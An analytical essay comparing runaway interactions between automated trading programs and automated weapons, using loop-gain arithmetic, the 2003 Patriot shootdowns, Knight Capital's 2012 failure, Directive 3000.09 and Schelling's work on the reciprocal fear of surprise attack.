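# Does adversarial intent make interacting military systems more or less stable than trading algorithms?

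## The comparison between automated markets and automated weapons

Trading algorithms are computer programs that place, change and cancel orders on financial markets without a person approving each one. The fastest, run by high-frequency traders, act within microseconds and react to other programs' orders, among other things. Armed forces have automated more slowly and in narrower areas. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once a person switches that mode on, the system detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself. More recently, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones have begun to reshape the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. Where both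 sides field such systems, each side's machines react partly to the other's.

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), though prices soon recovered. One program sold futures contracts faster as trading volume rose, and high-frequency traders drove the volume up by quickly reselling them. Researchers dispute how much this loop contributed to the crash.

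A flash crash is a sudden, deep and usually brief price collapse caused largely by automated orders interacting. By analogy, a "flash war" would be a rapid escalation in which opposing automated military systems set each other off. No flash war is known to have happened. The analogy also leaves out the fact that opposing forces are enemies, while traders compete for profit. Whether enmity makes runaway interactions more or less likely is an open question, and the people who popularized the analogy did not set out to answer it.

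### How the comparison developed

The comparison's best-known advocate is Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons and now directs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) starts from the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will eventually fail however carefully people run them. It adds that military systems, unlike nuclear reactors or spacecraft, must operate against enemies who want them to fail.

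Scharre lists six problems that an adversary adds to the risk of ordinary accidents. Information is incomplete, the pace of interaction accelerates, and the two sides' systems interact in ways that neither side's designers foresaw. The enemy can also hack a system, spoof it (feed it false data), or study and exploit its predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. The first two problems explain why a Soviet false alarm in September 1983 was so dangerous. A warning system reported five American missiles when its satellites had detected only sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Moscow had a hotline to Washington, but the United States would also have denied a real attack, so Soviet leaders could not have relied on a denial. They would have had only minutes to choose a response.

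The chapter's second case, the flash crash, closely fits the list. Rival traders also hide their algorithms from one another and work under time pressure, and some exploit the predictable behaviour of other people's programs. US prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market in roughly this way. In Scharre's account, then, markets are already adversarial. The one difference he singles out is that a regulator can halt trading, while war has no arbiter who can pause the fighting. Every item on his list is a new way to fail, so the list omits the possibility that an enemy might also make designers more careful.

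Scharre's 2018 book, *Army of None*, devoted a chapter to the comparison and brought the phrase "flash war" to a wide readership. The book focuses more on the danger of networks than of single weapons. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of emerging technology, described to Scharre two autonomous patrols facing each other on the India-Pakistan border, each with some permission to escalate in self-defence and linked to further systems behind it. Scharre repeated the argument in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), stressing that markets have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far or too fast, and that battlefields do not.

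By then, others were also comparing automated markets with automated weapons. Leys's law review note, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, included a section on the fear that competing algorithms could cause a "flash crash". CNAS's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) raised the question of whether the feedback loops seen in trading could arise between defence AIs. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, treats the 2010 crash as a warning about military AI and concludes that human oversight may only delay escalation unless some mechanism can halt it on all sides at once.

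Scharre's later statements are more measured than some of the claims he inspired. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he still poses flash war as a question and sees no good way to build a circuit breaker for combat. He also says that militaries have rarely used automatic defensive modes in actual conflicts, and he expects machine-speed warfare to grow over several decades.

### Tousley's objection

The most direct challenge to the comparison appears in *Army of None* itself. Scharre raised the flash crash with Bradford Tousley, then head of the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Tousley called automated trading a "great analogy" for the side effects of complex machines that nobody fully understands, and he agreed that the military has no way to call a time-out. But he was not worried about a flash war, because trades take place in microseconds, whereas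 missiles, aircraft and ships have to cross physical space. A hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, which he said gives people time to see what is happening and respond. He made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where a bad event can unfold in milliseconds.

In Bloomberg's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026), Scharre discussed what he regards as a third missile age, in which conventional ballistic missiles are spreading after their heavy use in Iran and Ukraine. These missiles still take minutes to reach their targets.

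But flight time limits only the munition. The decision to fire it moves at network speed, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. If two automated batteries fire within a second of each other, the next 20 minutes leave time to take shelter or telephone the other capital, but not to undo the exchange. Tousley's exception matters too, because the physical forces depend on the networks he exempts. A cyber exchange that blinded one side's early-warning sensors could look like the opening of an attack. There is little evidence either way. The book describes automated "hacking back", in which a program would counterattack without human approval, as a possible route to a flash cyberwar, and adds that there is no publicly known example of it.

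Tousley's argument does establish that people will usually have longer to intervene in a military spiral than in a market one, but whether a spiral starts depends on something else.

### Loop gain

From here on, an interaction is stable if a small disturbance dies out as the systems react to one another, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Suppose that side A responds to any activity it sees with *a* times as much, and side B responds with *b* times as much. The activity could be shares sold, aircraft scrambled or shots fired. If a disturbance of size *x* reaches A, A responds with *ax*, and B responds to that with *abx*. Each full round multiplies the disturbance by *ab*, so after *n* rounds its size is (*ab*)ⁿ*x*. The interaction is stable if *ab*, called the loop gain, is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1.

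*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how two booksellers' programs drove up the price of a book by reacting to each other. A colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found two new copies on Amazon, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy it elsewhere if an order came in.

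Each rule makes some commercial sense on its own, but together they give a loop gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268, so the price rose by about 27% a day and doubled about every three days. On the second day Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more increases at the same rate brought it to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it, and bordeebook's program, still applying the same multiplier, lowered its own price to $134.97.

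This loop ran at roughly one round a day but was still unstable, and it went through about ten rounds after Eisen's laboratory first saw it before anybody intervened. Whether a loop runs away depends on its gain, not its speed, which determines how long people have to notice. The case shows that a slow loop is no safer in itself than a fast one. It does not refute Tousley's point, because commanders in a standoff would probably watch more closely than booksellers watch a price list.

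An assertive military system with *a* = 1.2 answers every provocation with 20% more than it received. If the opposing system answers with *b* = 0.7, the loop gain is 0.84 and a disturbance halves about every four rounds, so one cautious side can be enough to keep the loop stable. If the opposing system answers with *b* = 0.9, it still gives back less than it gets, but the gain is 1.08 and the disturbance doubles about every nine rounds. Disturbances shrink only if *b* is below 1/*a*, which is 0.83 here. This threshold drops as the other side grows more aggressive, falling to 0.5 against *a* = 2. The bookseller profnath was technically the restrained party in its loop, but it undercut its rival by less than a fifth of 1%, when stopping the spiral would have required undercutting by more than 21%.

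Provocations accumulate even in a stable loop. With a gain of 0.84, those that A faces over the whole episode add up to 1/(1 − 0.84) = 6.25 times the original disturbance.

Governments set these factors through policy as well as code. *Army of None* recounts that in 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, and Japan sent a fighter to intercept it. Japan then announced that it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, a harsher rule than it applied to crewed aircraft. China replied that it would treat such an attack as an act of war and strike back. In effect, each government had announced a reaction factor above 1. No conflict followed, but that may be only because neither rule was tested.

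Real systems also ignore many small signals. Suppose the pair still has a gain of 1.08, but B does not react to anything smaller than 2. After a disturbance of 1, A responds with 1.2, B does nothing, and the exchange ends. After a disturbance of 2, A responds with 2.4, B answers with 2.16, and the growth begins. The threshold makes the pair stable against small shocks but leaves it unstable against larger ones. Much military restraint works like this. A conservative default is the restrained action, such as holding fire, that a system takes when it is uncertain, out of contact or faulty. It keeps weak or doubtful signals out of the loop but does not reduce the gain once a strong signal gets through. A ceiling instead limits how large the responses can grow, and Eisen remarked that neither bookseller's program had a built-in sanity check on the prices it produced.

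The arithmetic leaves out delays, changes in the kind of response (a jammed radar may bring a missile in return), and third parties that join in. It also leaves out learning, through which programs change their own *a* and *b* as they run. Hammond and colleagues make this distinction between agents with fixed strategies and agents whose strategies change as part of the system's dynamics. They also group the flash crash with Lewis Fry Richardson's work on military conflict under feedback loops, which can either amplify or dampen changes. This grouping gives some support for using a single measure of stability for both markets and weapons.

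### Two claims about enemies

The caution claim holds that adversarial designers build in restraint, which makes military systems more stable than trading algorithms. In its strongest form, the argument is that a trading firm whose program overreacts loses money, but can offset the loss with the profit that the same quick reactions earn on ordinary days. A weapon that overreacts may kill its owner's troops or start a war its owner did not want, and good performance on ordinary days cannot make up for that. The enemy is also looking for reactions to exploit, so a system that responds strongly to every stimulus is easier to manipulate. Designers who know this will keep *a* low, set high thresholds, choose conservative defaults and hide the rules so that outsiders cannot learn what triggers a response. Because the loop gain is a product, restraint on one side may be enough.

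Nobody seems to have argued the caution claim in full, though several writers come close. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility, among others, that the added risks of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they rely on algorithms and where on people, but it is discussing nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that the prospect of machines killing their own side at high speed gives militaries a reason to keep people in the chain of decision, but it also argues that autonomous weapons are destabilising at the strategic level. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers have a "healthy scepticism" of these systems and that militaries tend to be conservative about such changes. All of this concerns how much to automate. The caution claim also requires the systems that do get built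 to react mildly to each other, and these writers say little about that.

The shared-interest claim supports the opposite conclusion, that military systems are less stable, because opponents lack the common stake in stability that market participants have. An exchange earns fees only while people trade. A liquidity provider, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices, needs a market that will open again tomorrow. Both can lose from a crash, so both have reason to accept halts and common rules, and some authority can oversee the whole loop. Nobody oversees the loop between enemies, where each side controls its own factor and may benefit from the other's malfunction. In its strongest form, the claim is that an enemy will also search for whatever input provokes the largest and most damaging reaction. The relevant *a* is then the worst one the opponent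 can find, which may be far above anything the designers measured in testing.

Scharre comes closest with his remark about the missing arbiter, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law follows him in asking for a brake that works on every side. But both are discussing an institution, while the shared-interest claim is about why anyone would build or respect one. That claim also appears to lack a full defence in print.

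The claims are partly compatible. Adversarial intent could make each designer more careful but also leave no one in control of the combined result of their choices. Stability would then depend on which effect is larger.

### Measuring how opposed two sides are

The shared-interest claim relies on the idea that enemies want opposite things. Game theory formalizes this idea as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the sides compete, but there are some outcomes that both want or both dread. Hammond and colleagues hold that nearly all real strategic interactions, including military ones, are mixed-motive. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) describes investing as a non-zero-sum game, so markets belong in this category too.

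Payoff correlation, written Γ, measures where a game falls between pure opposition and pure partnership. Galla and Farmer generate two-player games at random. Each player has *N* possible moves, and each payoff is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/*N*. For any pair of moves, the expected product of the two players' payoffs is Γ/*N*. Dividing this covariance by the variance gives Γ, so Γ is an ordinary correlation coefficient. At −1 the game is zero-sum, and at 0 the payoffs are unrelated. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) uses negative values for competitive games, positive values for cooperative ones, and 1 for games in which the two players' payoffs are perfectly correlated.

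Suppose, as an invented example, that two forces face each other and each can advance or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one advances, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. Over these outcomes the contest is zero-sum, and Γ, the correlation between the two sides' payoffs, is −1. If both advance, they fight. When each side gets −1 from fighting, the correlation over all four outcomes is −0.45, so the sides are still mostly opposed. When each gets −10, the correlation is +0.95. The two sides have the same dispute as before, but their payoffs now move almost in step because the loss they share from fighting is much larger than anything one can gain from the other.

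Hostility is therefore different from opposed interests, and enemies can in theory have a high Γ. But Γ gives equal weight to every outcome, including those neither side expects to reach, and it does not measure whether each side believes the other dreads the war as much as it does.

### Stability and harm

Much of the alarm about flash wars concerns how bad one would be rather than how likely one is. Scharre splits the risk of an autonomous system into the probability of a failure and its consequences. The consequences depend on how hazardous the task is and how long the system runs before a person can correct it. Loop gain is a factor in the probability of failure.

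Several comparisons between markets and weapons are about the consequences of failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts crashes that affect only money with escalating violence. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) contrasts the stock market's recovery from the flash crash with the destruction from a single nuclear weapon, which nobody could fully repair. Both points are sound, but neither is evidence that military systems are less stable than financial ones. If military systems went out of control a hundredth as often as trading programs, but did ten thousand times the damage each time, they would be more stable and still do a hundred times as much harm.

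Harm does affect stability in one way, through fear. The caution claim assumes that designers restrain their systems because they fear what an uncontrolled exchange would do. The designers themselves must feel that fear when they choose the thresholds and defaults.

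## Caution built into automated weapons and into trading programs

Designers worry more immediately about the weapon hitting the wrong target than about an uncontrolled exchange. An enemy makes this more likely by trying to cause it. Suppose a munition circles over an area and attacks any radar that matches its library. An opponent who learns this can switch on a cheap transmitter in an empty field to waste the munition, or beside a hospital to draw the attack there. Neither trick requires access to the weapon's software, and both are examples of what Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

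Weapons of the same type run the same software, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side at once, and each could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. He doubts that testing can rule this out. The most rigorous testing he cites leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code, and the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At that rate, 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain.

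An enemy could also benefit from the political damage. In a June letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption of autonomous weapons against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether adversaries were seeking to use such incidents to deprive the United States of its bases and overflight rights in allied countries. Commanders have a personal reason to avoid these incidents too, because an officer whose battery shoots down an ally will face an inquiry.

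All of this gives designers good reason to make a weapon slow to classify something as a target, but much less reason to make its response mild once it has, and loop gain depends on that response. Holding fire can also be fatal, because a ship that waits to be certain about an incoming missile may be hit.

### From human approval to automatic fire

Scharre classifies weapons by how much control a person has while they operate. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised weapon continues unless somebody stops it, and a fully autonomous one operates where nobody can intervene in time. The American HARM missile, which homes in on a radar that a person has chosen, is semi-autonomous. The Harpy, a munition that searches a wide area for radars and selects its own target, is fully autonomous.

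Human approval of each shot is the most familiar safeguard. Scharre points out that an operator may not realize a weapon is failing until it has hit something it should not have, but can then limit the damage by refusing the next shot. Supervision is weaker because the person must notice the fault and act before the machine does more harm. Scharre compares it to handing someone the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which he calls an illusion of control.

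The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator approves each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at whatever meets its criteria. Crews can choose different modes for different threats. They have the most reason to choose automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision.

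Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, divides the decision to fire more finely. *Army of None* describes how crews prepare engagement rules, called doctrine statements, in advance. Each statement combines criteria such as a contact's speed, altitude, heading and identification signal, and sets how much the system may do by itself when a contact meets them. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires without further approval. In any mode, however, no missile can launch until someone turns a physical key called the fire inhibit switch.

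People can also introduce errors. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported it as descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

Other safeguards work without anyone watching. A designer can confine a weapon to a set area and have it shut down after a set period, or program it to stop and ask for orders when conditions no longer match those its commander expected. Asking for orders requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, so the designer also has to choose what the weapon does when nobody answers, and the conservative default is to hold fire.

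### Directive 3000.09

The United States first adopted a policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy, Directive 3000.09, is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

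New autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before they enter service. A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets requires a new review, as does a substantial change in the countermeasures the department expects from an adversary. The rule on countermeasures directly supports the claim about caution, because it makes an adversary's expected behavior a reason for review.

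The directive's exceptions are wide, however. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, although Tousley, who otherwise dismissed the idea of a flash war, thought events in cyberspace could move faster than people could keep up with.

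The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a weapon deceived by an enemy has failed in the same sense as one with a software bug. But the department adds that minimizing failure does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Reviewers have to check the risk to people and objects that are not targets, but not whether the weapon's response to a genuine target might provoke a larger response. The testing for emergent behaviour comes closest to such a check. A test team could interpret it to include the reactions of an opposing automated system, but the directive does not require this.

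The policy also hasn't become much stricter over time. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that summer. In mid-August *DoW Directives*, the official list kept by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement seems to have been made public by early December.

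The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would write the policy's human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require the department to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, but it does not specify what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

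Britain's rules are similarly flexible. A Ministry of Defence joint service publication of November 2024 sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight" for British forces, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The ministry's wider policy calls for human involvement suited to the context. This can be live supervision or limits set in advance, so a British commander could also let a weapon fire automatically within fixed bounds.

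### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to its base. The system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found several causes. The classification criteria were broader than the Iraqi threat required, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment, so its crew could not check the contact against a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen.

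A person made the final decision here, but this safeguard did little good because almost all of the person's information came from the machine. The inquiry also noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by ordering Patriot launchers to stay on standby, so that a crew would have to bring them to "ready" before any missile could launch. On 2 April, a battery advancing towards Baghdad detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None*, the track was false and was probably caused by interference from another Patriot radar. The commander ordered the launchers to ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, it immediately fired two interceptors. With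 no missile to hit, they homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby order prevented automatic firing only until an operator switched the battery to "ready", and the false alarm gave the operator a good reason to do so. In automatic mode, "ready" meant that the battery would fire at once. The order would have worked if "ready" had meant that the crew could now consider whether to fire.

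In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened areas the Patriots defended. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but these shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot engagements because there were so few enemy targets.

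Fear of killing one's own side therefore quickly produced restraint, but the restraint did not work. Neither shootdown was a runaway interaction, because no opposing system was responding to the Patriots. The incidents are evidence about how readily a weapon fires, but they do not show what would have happened if the other side had been able to fire back.

A third incident comes closer to a loop. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further. The radar's routine operation had set off the aircraft's warning, and the pilot had no time to investigate before firing.

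### Knight Capital

The other half of the caution claim is that trading firms take less care. Knight Capital, an American broker whose software failed on 1 August 2012, seems to be a good example. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on after that, it would keep trading even when the customer's order was complete.

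In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to begin. The new code reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. The function kept sending small orders regardless of how many had already gone through. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want, had sold $3.15 billion of stock it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

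Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails referring to an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The account holding the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that size. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

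Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce live quotes. It fixed that fault but did not check more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. The Patriot commanders' standby order was a similarly narrow fix.

Knight's failure differed from a flash crash because its router would have kept trading however other programs reacted. The router had lost the count that should have stopped it. Its orders disturbed the market, and in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But the case mainly shows that a firm can fail to restrain its own program, and it has little bearing on whether trading programs amplify one another.

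### Limits on orders before they reach the market

Knight also violated the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that check orders before they go out. These must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must manage the controls directly and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The rule ended "naked access", in which some customers sent orders to exchanges under a broker's name without the broker checking them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

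European rules, in force since January 2018, are more detailed. Firms that trade by algorithm must set price limits, maximum order sizes and a maximum number of messages to the exchange. They need a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Another control shuts down a strategy after it has repeated itself a preset number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This control resembles the American requirement that a weapon break off an engagement or request operator input, and it was designed for failures like Knight's.

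European firms must also test that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working in stressed markets. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent requirement, although American weapons developers do have to consider what the enemy might do to the weapon.

Trading programs therefore do have built-in caution. They had less before 2010, at least when customers had naked access, but regulators have since required firms to install automatic limits. These are often more precise than the military rules, because software can enforce a numerical capital limit but not a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment."

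### Who demands caution, and who pays when it fails

A trading firm answers to an outside regulator, which can inspect it, fine it and publish what went wrong. The SEC's order against Knight is detailed enough for a rival to check its own servers for the same fault. The Pentagon, by contrast, writes its own directive, reviews its own weapons and can waive the review. Its officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons have been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever turned a weapon down, or how strictly they apply the standard. An enemy can also expose a weapon's faults, but it does so in combat.

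Knight's owners suffered for their firm's carelessness almost immediately. The trading loss was a far greater punishment than the SEC's penalty, which was less than 3% as large. Knight needed a rescue from outside investors within days. Any firm that could lose its own capital in 45 minutes has a strong reason to prevent runaway orders. It has less reason to worry about selling into a falling market, because selling early may save it money while the fall hurts everyone else. This is why European regulators had to require tests for disorderly trading.

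Mistakes with the Patriot killed three airmen but did not endanger the people who had written its classification criteria and trained its crews. Those people still have a reason to be careful, because they care about their comrades, allies and careers, and for many people that is a stronger reason than money. But this concern covers only their own side. If an automated exchange kills enemy soldiers, the force that built the weapon may count the deaths as a success, even when they make a larger reply more likely. Designers in both fields therefore have good reasons to prevent accidents that hurt their own organization, but weaker reasons to limit their part in a spiral.

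### What the safeguards do to the loop

The table sorts the safeguards by whether they lower the loop gain, raise the threshold for reacting, or do neither.

| Safeguard | Effect on the interaction |
|---|---|
| Human approval of each shot | Lowers loop gain if people refuse some of the shots that the machine proposes |
| Automatic fire only against incoming missiles | Usually lowers loop gain, because interceptors give the other side little to react to |
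| Identification criteria, including Aegis doctrine statements | Raise the threshold for reacting |
| Price, order-size and message limits | Neither for ordinary orders; they put a ceiling on large reactions |
| Capital limits, ammunition, limits of area and time | Neither; they end the exchange once the allowance runs out |
| Firing keys, standby orders and kill functions | Neither until someone uses them, and then they break the loop |
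| Stopping to ask for orders; the European limit on repeats | Neither at first; they break the loop when a preset condition is met |
| Testing, senior review and cybersecurity | Neither directly; they reduce the false alarms that could start an exchange |

Few of these safeguards lower the gain. Human approval does so only if operators use their own judgment and refuse some of the shots the system proposes, and the Tornado's loss puts that in doubt. In the earlier example, sides A and B have reaction factors of 1.2 and 0.9, so the loop gain is 1.08. If A's operators refuse just one proposed shot in ten, A's factor falls to 1.08 and the gain to 0.97, so disturbances slowly die out. If they approve everything the system recommends, as a crew with a minute to decide and no other information is likely to do, the gain stays at 1.08 and approval only slows the exchange down.

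A ceiling on the size of each response, by contrast, stops the exchange from growing but doesn't end it. If A's responses in the same pair cannot exceed 10, the exchange grows until A reaches 10 and B answers with 9, then continues at that level indefinitely. A limit on A's total response works better because it ends the exchange, provided A cannot replenish its stock. If the original disturbance was 1 and A has a stock of 100, the stock runs out in the 27th round. Every weapon has such a limit because its ammunition is finite, whether or not its designer was cautious. A trading program has no physical equivalent, so the capital limit in the Market Access Rule has to serve the same purpose.

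The restriction to defence against incoming missiles may be the most useful military safeguard for stability. When a Patriot destroys a ballistic missile, the enemy's systems have little new to respond to. This makes the Pentagon's decision to exempt supervised defensive weapons from senior review easier to justify on escalation grounds. But the safeguard depends on the battery identifying its target correctly. Shooting down an enemy passenger jet mistaken for a missile would give the other side strong reason to respond, and both Patriot shootdowns began with a false identification of a missile.

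## How an enemy pushes designers toward speed and automatic attack

A battery that takes longer to identify its target is less likely to shoot down an airliner, but more likely to let a missile through. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this conflict the always/never dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, wrote that "always" meant political leaders wanted American commanders to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year. Sagan thought it was impossible to meet both demands.

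Locks, codes and second signatures help ensure that a weapon is never fired by accident or without authorization. In peacetime they do little harm, because a weapon that fails to fire in a test can be tried again the next day. They become riskier when an enemy can strike first, because a force that is slow to respond may lose its weapons, its commander or its radio links before it can fire. The more an enemy can destroy in the opening minutes, the greater the risk from each safeguard.

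The same applies to much smaller weapons, such as the Phalanx, an American naval gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, notes that crews can set it to fire by itself for this reason. Leys adds that automation is both a result and a cause of faster warfare. Each side automates because the other has become faster, and so becomes faster itself.

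### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Suppose a country would lose 60 units in a war if it struck first, 100 if the enemy did, and nothing if there were peace. If the country believes an attack is coming with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. It loses 60 by striking first whether or not the enemy was about to attack, so striking looks better once *p* is above 60%. If faster missiles and better sensors then allow a first strike to destroy more of the enemy's forces, and the loss from striking first falls to 30, striking looks better once *p* is above 30%, although neither government has become more hostile.

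Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). It is the gap in value between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and suffering a first strike. He used it to criticize a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would hardly have increased its losses from striking first. But they would have done a lot of damage if the United States had fired first. In the example above, raising the loss from suffering a first strike from 100 to 200 would also reduce the threshold from 60% to 30%. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect. They survive a surprise attack and can retaliate, so striking first becomes nearly as bad as being struck,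 and the threshold approaches 100%.

So far the probability *p* has been fixed, but each side's fear can increase the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

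Schelling expected these fears to build on each other gradually, but in his first model they do not. He values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that probability is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking only 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If it is 80%, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back 0.04, so both attack at once. Fear adds nothing to the original danger until the probability passes 50%, when war becomes certain.

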